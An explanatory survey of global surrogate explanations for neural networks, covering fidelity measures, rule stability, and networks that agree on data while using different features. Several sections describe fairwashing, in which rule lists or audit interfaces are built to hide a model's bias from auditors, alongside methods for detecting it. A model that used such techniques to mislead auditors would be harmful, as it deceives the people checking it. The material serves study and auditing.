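R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the network's average output on the test cases. A surrogate that always outputs f̄ scores 0, so a surrogate can't score well by giving a constant answer. But R² also depends on how much the network's outputs vary. If the surrogate is typically off by 1, R² is 0.94 when the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 4, but only 0.36 when their standard deviation is 1.25.

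### The same rules on different people

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) tests how fidelity changes when the population changes. The researchers fitted rules to a five-layer network using data on people from one place, then scored the same rules on people from another. The three datasets cover defendants on bail in two states, students in two school districts and patients in two counties. Each cell below gives fidelity first on the people used to fit the rules, then on the people from the other place.

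| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (one two-level rule set) | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, one rule set per subgroup | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE's rules lost more than a fifth of their fidelity on every dataset when tested on new people. With two classes, always giving the network's more common answer matches the network at least half the time, so a score of 0.51 is at most slightly better than a constant answer. ROPE, the researchers' own method, shifts each input slightly in several random ways and fits the rules to the worst result. ROPE's single rule set had lower fidelity than MUSE's on the original people but higher fidelity on the new ones.

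Some of MUSE's drop may come from overfitting rather than the change of place. The first score in each pair is inflated because it was measured on the same people the rules were fitted to. A held-out sample from the first place would have separated the two effects.

### Fidelity, size and coverage

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the design of a surrogate as a trade-off on a stated set of inputs U, which it calls the use set. In simplified form, the task is to choose the readable model g that minimises

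disagreement(g, f; U) + λ · complexity(g)

Complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much fidelity the user will give up for a simpler model. Changing U can change which model is best.

A third quantity, coverage, is the share of inputs that the explanation applies to. Suppose a set has three rules. The first covers 50% of cases and matches the network on 98% of them, the second covers 30% and matches on 90%, and the third covers 20% and matches on 60%. Overall fidelity is 0.49 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.88, or 88%. Deleting the third rule raises fidelity on covered cases to 0.76/0.80 = 95%, but leaves 20% of cases without an explanation. Fidelity falls to 76% if those cases count as disagreements, so readers need to know the coverage to interpret the 95% score.

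Poyiadzi and colleagues study coverage by varying the size of the region that a surrogate has to describe. In one toy example, a tree with seven leaves agreed with a classifier on 92% of a grid of points spanning the data. Over a smaller region, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could do equally well. But an explanation that holds only in a tiny region is of little use elsewhere.

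They also trained a neural network on two interlocking half-moons of points and fitted linear surrogates inside circles of different sizes around one case. Smaller circles generally gave higher fidelity, but the first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. The network was the same throughout, so the feature's apparent effect depended on the chosen region as well as on the network.

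Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) put numbers on the trade-off between fidelity and size in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*. A model-based tree has a small linear formula in each leaf instead of a single answer. They compared four programs that build such trees, called SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. None of the models they explained was a neural network. One was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, trained on data from the function

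y = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ + noise

The effect of x₂ on y is 4 + 3x₃, so it changes smoothly with x₃. The formulas in the leaves cannot multiply two features, so the tree must approximate this change by cutting the data into slices. The table shows SLIM's results over 100 runs at three settings of its stopping rule.

| Average number of leaves | Range over 100 runs | Fidelity (R², held-out cases) |
|---|---|---|
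| 2.3 | 2–6 | 0.963 |
| 7.3 | 2–14 | 0.981 |
| 14.3 | 8–17 | 0.991 |

Two leaves capture most of the variation, and another twelve add less than three points. Each leaf has an intercept and three slopes, so the largest trees contain more than 50 coefficients that the leaf count doesn't include.

In a second experiment, the true function consisted of four linear pieces, separated by one yes/no feature and one threshold on x₁. With comparable stopping rules, SLIM and GUIDE produced trees with four leaves in every run. MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂ instead and needed many more leaves to reach similar fidelity. Someone reading their trees would wrongly conclude that the true function has thresholds on x₂.

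*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends that researchers report coverage and flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. This is good advice for rules too, because a fidelity score averaged over all inputs can hide a region where the rules match the network poorly.

### Matching the network and predicting the truth

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested whether a linear surrogate with high fidelity also captures what makes the network accurate. For each dataset, he trained a neural network on the true values, a linear surrogate on the network's outputs, and a baseline linear model on the true values. All figures below are R².

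| Dataset | Surrogate against network | Network against truth | Baseline against truth | Surrogate against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The first row is a sanity check. The curve, x · sin(x), is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and doesn't capture its shape. In the second row, the surrogate matches the network closely but predicts costs worse than a linear model trained without the network.

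The surrogate could not have beaten the baseline on the training data, because ordinary linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error there. The size of the gap is more informative. A surrogate fitted to the network also copies some of the network's errors, which here lowered its R² by 0.11. It also missed the nonlinear part of the network's function, which accounts for only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs but gives the network its advantage over a linear model.

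Eshbaugh then trained a network and a surrogate on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income, and tested both models on the poorest and richest areas. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors against the true prices, so lower is better.

| Test cases | Fidelity (R²) | Network error | Surrogate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
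| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate was much worse than the network in the middle and better than it at the top, although fidelity was almost the same in both. Fidelity dropped sharply at the bottom, and Eshbaugh concludes that the network behaves very nonlinearly there. But a narrower spread of outputs in poor areas would also lower R², and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

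These results are a reason not to use a faithful surrogate to draw conclusions about insurance costs or house prices. They are a weaker reason not to use it to describe the network, since an explanation of the network should reproduce its errors. They also don't show how the network works, because Eshbaugh compared only outputs. An R² of 0.92 is compatible with many different functions, and the network's 48 hidden units could compute any one of them in many ways.

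### Agreement without copying

A model can have high fidelity even if it has never seen the network's outputs. *Interpreting Random Forests* compares 12 ways of explaining a random forest on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets, using an ordinary decision tree trained on the true labels as a reference. In a simulation of recognising digits on a faulty seven-segment display, with 17 irrelevant features added, the reference tree agreed with the forest more often than any of the explanation methods did, including a tree trained on the forest's own outputs.

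This is probably because both models had learned the same task. It is therefore useful to check any surrogate by measuring how well a similar tree trained on the true labels matches the network. If both trees match it equally well, the surrogate's fidelity is weak evidence that it has captured anything specific to the network.

No method was best on every measure. SLIM came closest to the forest's outputs on 23 of the 28 real regression datasets, while inTrees had the best average rank for classification. Methods that closely matched the forest's outputs didn't always use the same features as the forest.

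The rankings may not carry over from forests to neural networks. A forest is built from threshold checks on single features, so a large enough tree can copy it exactly. A network's boundary between classes can be slanted or curved, and a tree can then only approximate it with steps.

### Whether the same rules come out again

*Interpreting Random Forests* shows that the choice of method affects which rules a user gets, but it didn't measure whether one method gives the same rules when run again. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) tested this in *Approximation Trees*, also with random forests. If two possible splits are almost equally good, chance differences in the sampled inputs can determine which one is chosen, and every later split then changes too.

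Their program estimates the probability that a fresh sample would lead to a different split. If that probability is above a chosen limit α, it draws more inputs and has the forest label them. The new sample size is roughly

n′ = n · (z(α) / z(p))²

where p is the current probability of a different choice and z(·) is the matching cutoff on a standard bell curve. With 1,000 inputs, p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the program needs about 6,000. Near-ties can require far more.

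The researchers then extracted a tree from the same forest 100 times at each of three limits: 10,000, 100,000 and a million generated inputs per split. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the limit hardly changed this. But their structure varied between runs at the two lower limits, and all 100 runs gave the same tree only at a limit of a million. A user with one tree and a fidelity score of 95% could not have known whether another run would produce different rules.

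The method produced the same tree in 86 of 100 runs on real data from an 88-question depression survey, using up to 500,000 generated inputs per split. But in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022), it did not produce a stable structure for trees of depth three on a breast-cancer dataset.

Zhou and colleagues argue that instability matters less if the tree replaces the model, because the tree then makes the predictions. If the tree is meant to explain the model, its structure should not depend on chance. But stability doesn't prove that an explanation is good, since a rule that always predicts "no" would also come out the same every time.

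### Training a network to suit simple rules

Instead of searching for better rules, a developer can train the network so that simple rules fit it. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced one such method, tree regularisation, in *Beyond Sparsity*. Training minimises

prediction error + λ · average path length

To find the path length, the program fits a decision tree to the network's current outputs and counts the checks each case passes through. If half the patients reach a leaf after one check and half after three, the average path length is two. Standard training requires the rate at which this penalty changes with each weight, which tree fitting does not provide. The researchers therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights.

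They tested the method on speech recordings and on the records of patients with HIV or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Among networks whose trees needed 2 to 10 checks on average, tree regularisation raised AUC on the sepsis data by 0.05 to 0.1 compared with standard penalties on the weights. This comparison holds tree size fixed, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by requiring a small tree.

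The trees matched their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome, with the lowest fidelity for death in hospital. A sepsis specialist noticed that the tree for this outcome predicted a high risk of death for some young patients without organ failure and a low risk for some with it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But with fidelity near 81%, the tree and the network may disagree on such patients, so someone would need to run them through the network before attributing the pattern to it.

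Strong tree regularisation also made the rules more repeatable. On a synthetic task, seven of ten networks trained from different random starting weights gave exactly the same tree. On the speech data, the method made each pass about 4% longer than in standard training when the researchers updated the second network only every 25 passes. Wu and Parbhoo (2019) propose a regional version for tasks that one small tree describes poorly, in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. This version encourages the network to resemble a small tree within each of several predefined groups of cases.

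Nanfack, Temple and Frénay (2021), in *Global Explanations with Decision Rules*, train the network and its rules together. Their rule model, STruGMA, represents each rule as a box with slightly soft edges, so that standard training can move them gradually. The method starts with boxes placed around clusters of training cases in each class, then alternates between two steps. The first step trains the network on the true labels, with a penalty for differing from the boxes on inputs drawn from the rule model. The second refits the boxes to the network's outputs. The explanation is an ordinary decision tree fitted to the finished network.

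The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. "Before" means ordinary training, and "after" means training with STruGMA. The last column is the accuracy of a decision tree trained directly on the true labels.

| Dataset | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Network accuracy before | Network accuracy after | Ordinary tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 96.0 | 96.5 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
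| German credit | 77.3 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 71.1 |
| Ionosphere | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Gamma rays | 93.3 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| Pima diabetes | 88.4 | 92.0 | 75.4 | 73.1 | 72.0 |
| Waveform | 80.3 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 75.2 |
| Wine | 89.2 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 87.8 |

Fidelity rose on every dataset, by half a point to about four points, though several of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Network accuracy fell on five datasets, by at most 2.3 points, and rose slightly on two. On the bank and gamma-ray data, the ordinary tree was more accurate than the retrained network, so a user who cared only about accuracy and readability could have used that tree instead.

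Both methods aim to simplify the network's outputs. Two networks with identical outputs would have the same path length and the same STruGMA penalty, even if their hidden layers worked differently. A better fidelity score after such training therefore still measures only how closely the surrogate matches the network's outputs.

The larger problem is that the rules now describe a different network. This is acceptable for a developer who hasn't chosen a model yet. But a bank that has already refused loans using one network can't explain those refusals with rules from a retrained one, which might have approved some of the applicants.

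## Can rules match a network's outputs and still compute something different?

Rules can match a network's outputs and still compute something different. Suppose a bank's network approves a loan when feature A is 1 and refuses it when A is 0, while a surrogate applies the same rule to feature B. In the bank's records of 100 applicants, A equals B for 98, so the surrogate and the network make the same decision for those 98 while using different features.

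| A | B | Network | Surrogate | Applicants in the records | Share if A and B are independent coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | approve | approve | 49 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | approve | refuse | 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | refuse | approve | 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | 49 | 25% |

The surrogate matches the network only when A equals B, which is true of 98% of the records, so its fidelity on the records is 98%. On inputs where A and B are independent fair coin flips, its fidelity is 50%, no better than guessing. Other checks on the records or similar data don't reveal this problem. Macro-F1 on the records is also 0.98, and the surrogate does far better than a rule that approves everyone, which matches the network on only 50% of them. A held-out sample of similar applicants would give about the same results.

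The rule still gives the wrong reason for every decision. An applicant with neither feature who read the rule would try to obtain B and reapply, and the network would refuse them again. If 20 of the 49 applicants with neither feature obtained B, fidelity would fall to 78%, even though the network and the rule had not changed.

A tree learner given both features would select A, because A matches the network on all 100 records. The surrogate may use B because the analyst left A out of its features, or because A is a complicated combination of columns that no short rule can express, while B is a single column. If A equalled B in all 100 records, the tree learner's choice between them would be arbitrary.

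### Different functions that agree on the records

The network and the surrogate in the loan example compute different functions, and a single query can show this if the applicant has A = 1 and B = 0. A tester who draws 100 new applicants like those in the records has a 13% chance of seeing no disagreement. If the tester sets each input by a coin flip instead, the chance of seeing no disagreement in ten queries is one in 1,024.

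Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, write that when rules are fitted only to a network's outputs, the surrogate and the network "could fit different curves" and still arrive at the same output. They attribute this to the surrogate's lack of information about the network's parameters, so they use the network's gradients when fitting their own rules.

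A tester can try all four inputs when there are two yes/no features, but fifty features give about 10¹⁵ inputs, so the tester has to sample. If n random queries turn up no disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than about 3/n of the population the queries came from, but this bound doesn't apply to other populations.

A tester can make any number of realistic queries and still miss a difference between the rules and the network. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an example much like the loan network. Their model has two numerical features, x₁, which users find acceptable, and x₂, which they don't. The two are always equal in the population. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero. The explanation therefore matches the model on every input that can occur,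 even though it uses the acceptable feature and the model uses the objectionable one. Their outputs differ only on artificial queries, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. A tester needs such a query to find out whether the model uses x₂, but not to predict the model's outputs.

### One function computed by two procedures

Two networks can also give the same output on every possible input and reach it by different steps. The simplest network for the loan example has one hidden unit, which switches on when A is 1, and it approves the loan when that unit is on. Another network has two hidden units:

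- unit 1 is on when A + B − 1.5 > 0, that is, when A and B are both 1
- unit 2 is on when A − B − 0.5 > 0, that is, when A is 1 and B is 0

This network approves the loan when either unit is on.

| A | B | One-unit network: its unit | Two-unit network: unit 1 | Two-unit network: unit 2 | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | on | on | off | approve |
| 1 | 0 | on | off | on | approve |
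| 0 | 1 | off | off | off | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | off | off | off | refuse |

The rule "approve if A is 1" has perfect fidelity to both networks on all inputs. But it describes the steps of only the one-unit network, because the two-unit network also sorts applicants by B as an intermediate step. Queries can't distinguish the networks, because a query returns only an output and the outputs are identical. Input gradients can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function either, because the gradient depends only on the function.

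This doesn't matter for predicting which applicants the bank will approve, but it does matter to an engineer who edits the network. Switching off unit 2 makes the two-unit network refuse applicants with A = 1 and B = 0, yet the rule gives no indication that B could ever affect a decision.

### Networks that are right for different reasons

The loan example is artificial, but real training also produces models that agree on the data and rely on different features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, produced such networks on purpose. They added a penalty on the input gradient to the usual training objective:

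prediction error + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (m_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ · Σ (weights)²

Here x_nd is feature d of case n, and p_nk is the network's probability of class k for that case. The mask m_nd is 1 if the researchers want the network to ignore that feature in that case, and 0 otherwise. The middle term grows when a small change in a masked feature would change the network's probabilities. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights.

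Their clearest test used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In class 2, neither condition held. A network could therefore classify every image correctly using only the four corners or only the three middle pixels of the top row.

With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule whatever its random starting weights. When the researchers masked the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took masks on about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or just 50 if every training batch included them. Over a wide range of penalties and numbers of masked images, the network learned a mixture of the two rules. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, suggests that the corner rule may be easier to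 learn because four matching corners have only four possible colour patterns, while the three different colours in the top-row rule have 24.

The researchers also found the second rule without marking any pixels by hand. They trained a network, masked the inputs where its gradient was largest, trained another network with that mask, and repeated this. The first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected if only two rules work.

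A surrogate fitted to the corner network's outputs on these images would match the top-row network equally well, so its fidelity score could not show which network it described. The two networks would give different outputs on an image that meets just one of the two conditions, but the dataset contains no such image.

On more realistic data, the networks were equally accurate only under some conditions. In one test, Ross and colleagues put a grey patch in a corner of each handwritten digit. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing, compared with 98% and 96% on digits without patches. Masking the patches brought test accuracy back to the level of the patch-free digits. Both kinds of network did well on the training images, but the test images showed that the ordinary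 one depended on the patch.

In another test, they joined flower measurements to the records of breast-cancer patients, so that either set of features could predict the class. An ordinary network's average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they masked the flower measurements in training, accuracy was almost the same with and without them in the test data. Ross concludes that real data often contain enough redundancy for accuracy to stay high while the boundary between the classes moves a long way.

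### Choosing the rules that look fair

If many rule sets match a network about equally well, a company can publish the one that makes it look best. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In its hypothetical example, a group of people who believe a model has treated them unfairly demand an explanation, and the company gives them a rule list that matches the model's decisions on their cases but shows less bias.

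Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

Disagreement is one minus fidelity. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often the rules give the favourable output:

unfairness = |Pr[yes | group 1] − Pr[yes | group 2]|

Raising β narrows the gap but lowers fidelity. For each dataset, the researchers tried twelve settings of β and λ and kept 50 rule lists per setting. They then chose the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the model. The models in the table are random forests, but LaundryML also found usable lists for a neural network.

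| Dataset | Groups | Model's unfairness | Rules' unfairness | Rules' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | white and other defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second for the income forest and last for the rule list. On the reoffending data, race fell from fifth for the model to thirteenth for the rules. The income result is more worrying because a fidelity of about 91% would look respectable in many published studies, while an auditor would have good reason to reject the reoffending rules, which disagree with the model on a quarter of cases.

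Explaining decisions one at a time made the deception easier. The researchers took 2,634 women in the income data who had received the unfavourable output and whose nearest neighbours showed a gap of more than 0.05. With the highest setting of β, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same output as the forest and showed no gap among similar people.

Simple arithmetic shows why high fidelity allows this. Suppose a network gives "yes" to 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women, a gap of 13 points. A surrogate changes four men from "yes" to "no" and four women from "no" to "yes". The gap is now 26 − 21 = 5 points, and fidelity is still 192/200 = 96%. In general, if the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share d₁ of one group and d₂ of the other,

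change in the gap ≤ d₁ + d₂

Very high fidelity therefore limits how much a company can hide, but only if it holds within each group. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a surrogate with 99% fidelity overall may disagree with the network on a fifth of that minority.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and several of the same colleagues tested how widely the attack works, using four datasets, four kinds of model including neural networks, and four definitions of unfairness. They could always find a linear surrogate less than half as unfair as the model, with fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. The credit result is less impressive because the neural network's approval gap there was only about 3 points to begin with, compared with a gap of 28 points on reoffending.

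Testing such surrogates on people outside the group for whom the company built them may not expose them, since their fidelity and unfairness changed little on new people in the 2021 experiments. A surrogate built for one model also often worked for others. In one case on the income data, its fidelity was 95% for the neural network it came from and between 93% and 95% for three other models. This may be because all four models had learned the same task and mostly agreed with one another. Stable fidelity after a model update is therefore poor evidence that the surrogate doesn't misrepresent the model.

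### Leaving the objectionable feature out

A company can also remove an embarrassing feature from the rules while keeping the outputs almost unchanged, as the surrogate in the loan example does by replacing A with B. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such rules fool people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

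The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. The model was itself a set of rules, so that participants could read it, and was 83% accurate on held-out cases. To produce the explanations, they extended MUSE, the program for two-level rule sets. They removed every candidate condition that mentioned a banned feature and added a reward to the score for each desired feature that appeared anywhere in the rules.

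In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
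| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations describe the same model with nearly the same fidelity, but trust ranged from 9.1% to 88%. Students could only have been reacting to which features appeared, and the reasons they gave support this. They did so even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Only about ten students read each version, so the percentages are rough, but the small sample alone can't explain such a large difference.

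Another six students could use MUSE to see different views of the model, such as its behaviour for defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The test was very small, but it suggests an easy safeguard. An explanation with 98% fidelity should reproduce most of the racial gap in the model's outputs, so comparing the explanation's outputs for the two groups can reveal a gap that the list of features doesn't show.

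Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when a clean-looking explanation must exist. Three quantities matter:

- e, the disagreement between the model and the best rule set that may use any feature
- r, the disagreement between the model and the best model that avoids the banned features
- a, the extra disagreement that comes from banning those features when fitting rules to that second model

Then there is a rule set that doesn't use the banned features and whose disagreement with the original model is at most e + 2r + a. If e and r are both 1% and a is 0.5%, the disagreement is at most 3.5%. The important quantity is r, which is small when other features, such as a postcode, carry nearly the same information as the banned one, as B does for A in the loan example.

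### What an auditor can detect

An auditor who finds that a surrogate understates a network's unfairness can't conclude that someone cheated. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, show why. Let T be the share of the network's "yes" cases to which the surrogate also gives "yes", and F the share of the network's "no" cases to which the surrogate gives "yes". If the network approves a share p of a group, the surrogate approves T · p + F · (1 − p) of it. When T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

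surrogate's gap = (T − F) × network's gap

Suppose that, in every group, a surrogate gives a positive prediction for 95% of the cases the network labels positive (T = 0.95) and 5% of the cases it labels negative (F = 0.05). A 13-point gap between two groups' positive rates in the network then shrinks to 11.7 points in the surrogate. So even a surrogate that was not designed to mislead makes an unfair network look slightly fairer than it is when its error rates are the same across groups.

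A manipulated surrogate tends to make different mistakes in each group. In the earlier example, the surrogate approves 26 of the 30 men whom the network approved and no others, so T is 87% and F is 0%. It approves all 17 women whom the network approved and four others, so T is 100% and F is about 5%. The researchers' detector compares these rates between groups, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It requires only the two models' outputs on the complainants' cases. The measure was sometimes more than 0.6 higher for a manipulated surrogate than for an honest one. When the researchers acted as a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it, they could not reduce the surrogate's gap below 10 points.

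This test detects surrogates that look fair because they change the network's outputs. It would not catch the bail explanations if their few errors fell evenly on both groups, because those explanations hide a feature and leave the outputs nearly intact. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adds a caution about the test, noting that fidelity will differ somewhat between groups whenever a surrogate is imperfect.

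Better queries also help only if the answers come from the network itself. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a platform that has to give auditors an interface to its model. The platform can connect the interface to a fair surrogate while using a different model to make decisions for its users. An auditor with no other source of information can't distinguish this platform from a fair one, however many queries they send.

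The proposed remedy is to compare the interface's answers with decisions that real users received. The two won't match perfectly even on an honest platform, because the auditor may have to guess some features, such as a user's gender from a first name. In a test on the income data, that guess was right 94.2% of the time. At that rate, an honest platform should show about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and one that changed 10% of the answers should show about 19. With 127 of 750 queries used for these comparisons, the auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must measure the error rate of the guesses independently, because a platform that supplied the figure could inflate it to cover the mismatches.

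A network can also treat real people differently from invented ones. Attackers have used this against LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining single predictions, which query the model on altered inputs that often don't resemble real data. The attacked model discriminates against real people but seems to ignore the sensitive feature when it receives an altered input. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and finds that one quality score, AXE, always rates the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Global surrogates fitted to invented inputs should be vulnerable to the same attack. Artificial queries can expose a difference that doesn't show up in the records, as in the loan example, but an auditor also has to check the rules on real cases.

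### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use models that people can read instead of relying on surrogates. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, while any less faithful explanation is wrong for some people. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and Rudin concludes that users can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

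Rudin considers a surrogate's use of different features from the original model a more important problem than imperfect agreement with its predictions. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model that captures the effect of age badly can assign part of that effect to race, because the two are correlated. COMPAS may therefore not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The bail explanations hid a model's bias, whereas this surrogate may have wrongly suggested that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries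 of predictions" instead of explanations.

She also argues that keeping a black box causes practical problems. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't read the model may not know this and may fail to adjust for it. The score also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. An explanation of the score would not remove these errors, and it would give the court a second model to check.

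All this would matter less if readable models predicted much worse, but Rudin denies that they generally do. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

and no arrest for everyone else. Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such models. Limited data usually allow many different models to reach nearly the best accuracy, a collection known as a Rashomon set, and a large collection is likely to include a simple one. The same abundance of good models makes fairwashing possible, since a company can search the surrogates with high fidelity for one that looks fair.

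Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. Even there, Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were between 1.4 and 3 points less accurate than the networks on their four tasks, though a modern program that searches for the best small tree might do better. The dilemma about fidelity also needs a qualification, because a user can detect the wrong tenth of explanations by running both the network and the rules on each person and checking whether they disagree. The COMPAS example is the better argument because this check can't show whether two matching outputs came from the same features.

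### What defenders of surrogates can reply

An explanation can leave things out, or even be partly false, and still help people understand something. For example, physicists explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire by treating gas molecules as points that never attract one another. Real molecules do, but the attraction has little effect on whether the can bursts. A short decision tree might similarly explain a network while leaving out small corrections that rarely change the output.

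A surrogate can be defended as a useful idealisation only if it keeps whatever affects the network's output. The loan surrogate fails because it omits A, the only feature that affects the decision, and includes B, which has no effect. Its 98% fidelity can't reveal this, so the defence needs evidence about the features as well as the outputs. In the loan example, changing A and B separately and watching the network's output would show which one affects the decision.

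Some purposes require only predicting the network's outputs. A bank can use the B rule to forecast how many loans it will approve next month, and a manager can use it to make a quick guess about a typical applicant. These predictions are good as long as A and B remain correlated, but not if people act on the rule, as the applicants who obtained B did. When the question is only about outputs, such as whether the network approves two groups at different rates, the auditor can usually measure the network directly and has little need of a surrogate.

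If the bank uses the B rule instead of the network to decide who gets a loan, the rule correctly explains every new decision, and it no longer matters how the network worked. Rudin would welcome this, provided the rule is accurate enough. But like rules from a retrained network, the B rule can't explain refusals the original network has already made.

For tasks such as writing text, a short list of rules can't replace the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to make the deployed model more readable. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and passes its internal state through a layer of named concepts just before it chooses a word. The score for each possible word is then an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of comparable open models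 that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This is good evidence that Rudin's position can extend beyond tabular data with a modest loss in performance. But the sum explains only the last step, not how the ordinary, hard-to-read network before it works out which concepts apply.

Deploying readable rules also doesn't make them fair. Suppose A is belonging to a demographic group and B is living in a particular district. Among the applicants in the bank's records, the B rule would approve 98% of one group and 2% of the other. The bank would be explaining its decisions completely accurately without ever mentioning the group.

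## How do gradient-informed methods build rules?

A gradient-informed method uses the network's input gradients to select or transform features before it fits rules. This gives the rule learner evidence about which features affect the network's output, as well as which ones predict it.

### The gradient in the loan example

The network in the loan example approves applicants who have feature A, the surrogate approves those who have feature B, and the two make the same decision on 98 of the 100 records. The decision itself has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so suppose that the network first computes a probability of approval,

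p = 1 / (1 + e^−(6A − 3))

and approves when p is above 0.5. An applicant with A gets a probability of 0.953, and one without A gets 0.047. In both cases the gradient for A is 6 × 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.27. B doesn't appear in the formula, so its gradient is zero. If the surrogate uses the same formula with B in place of A, its gradient is zero for A and 0.27 for B.

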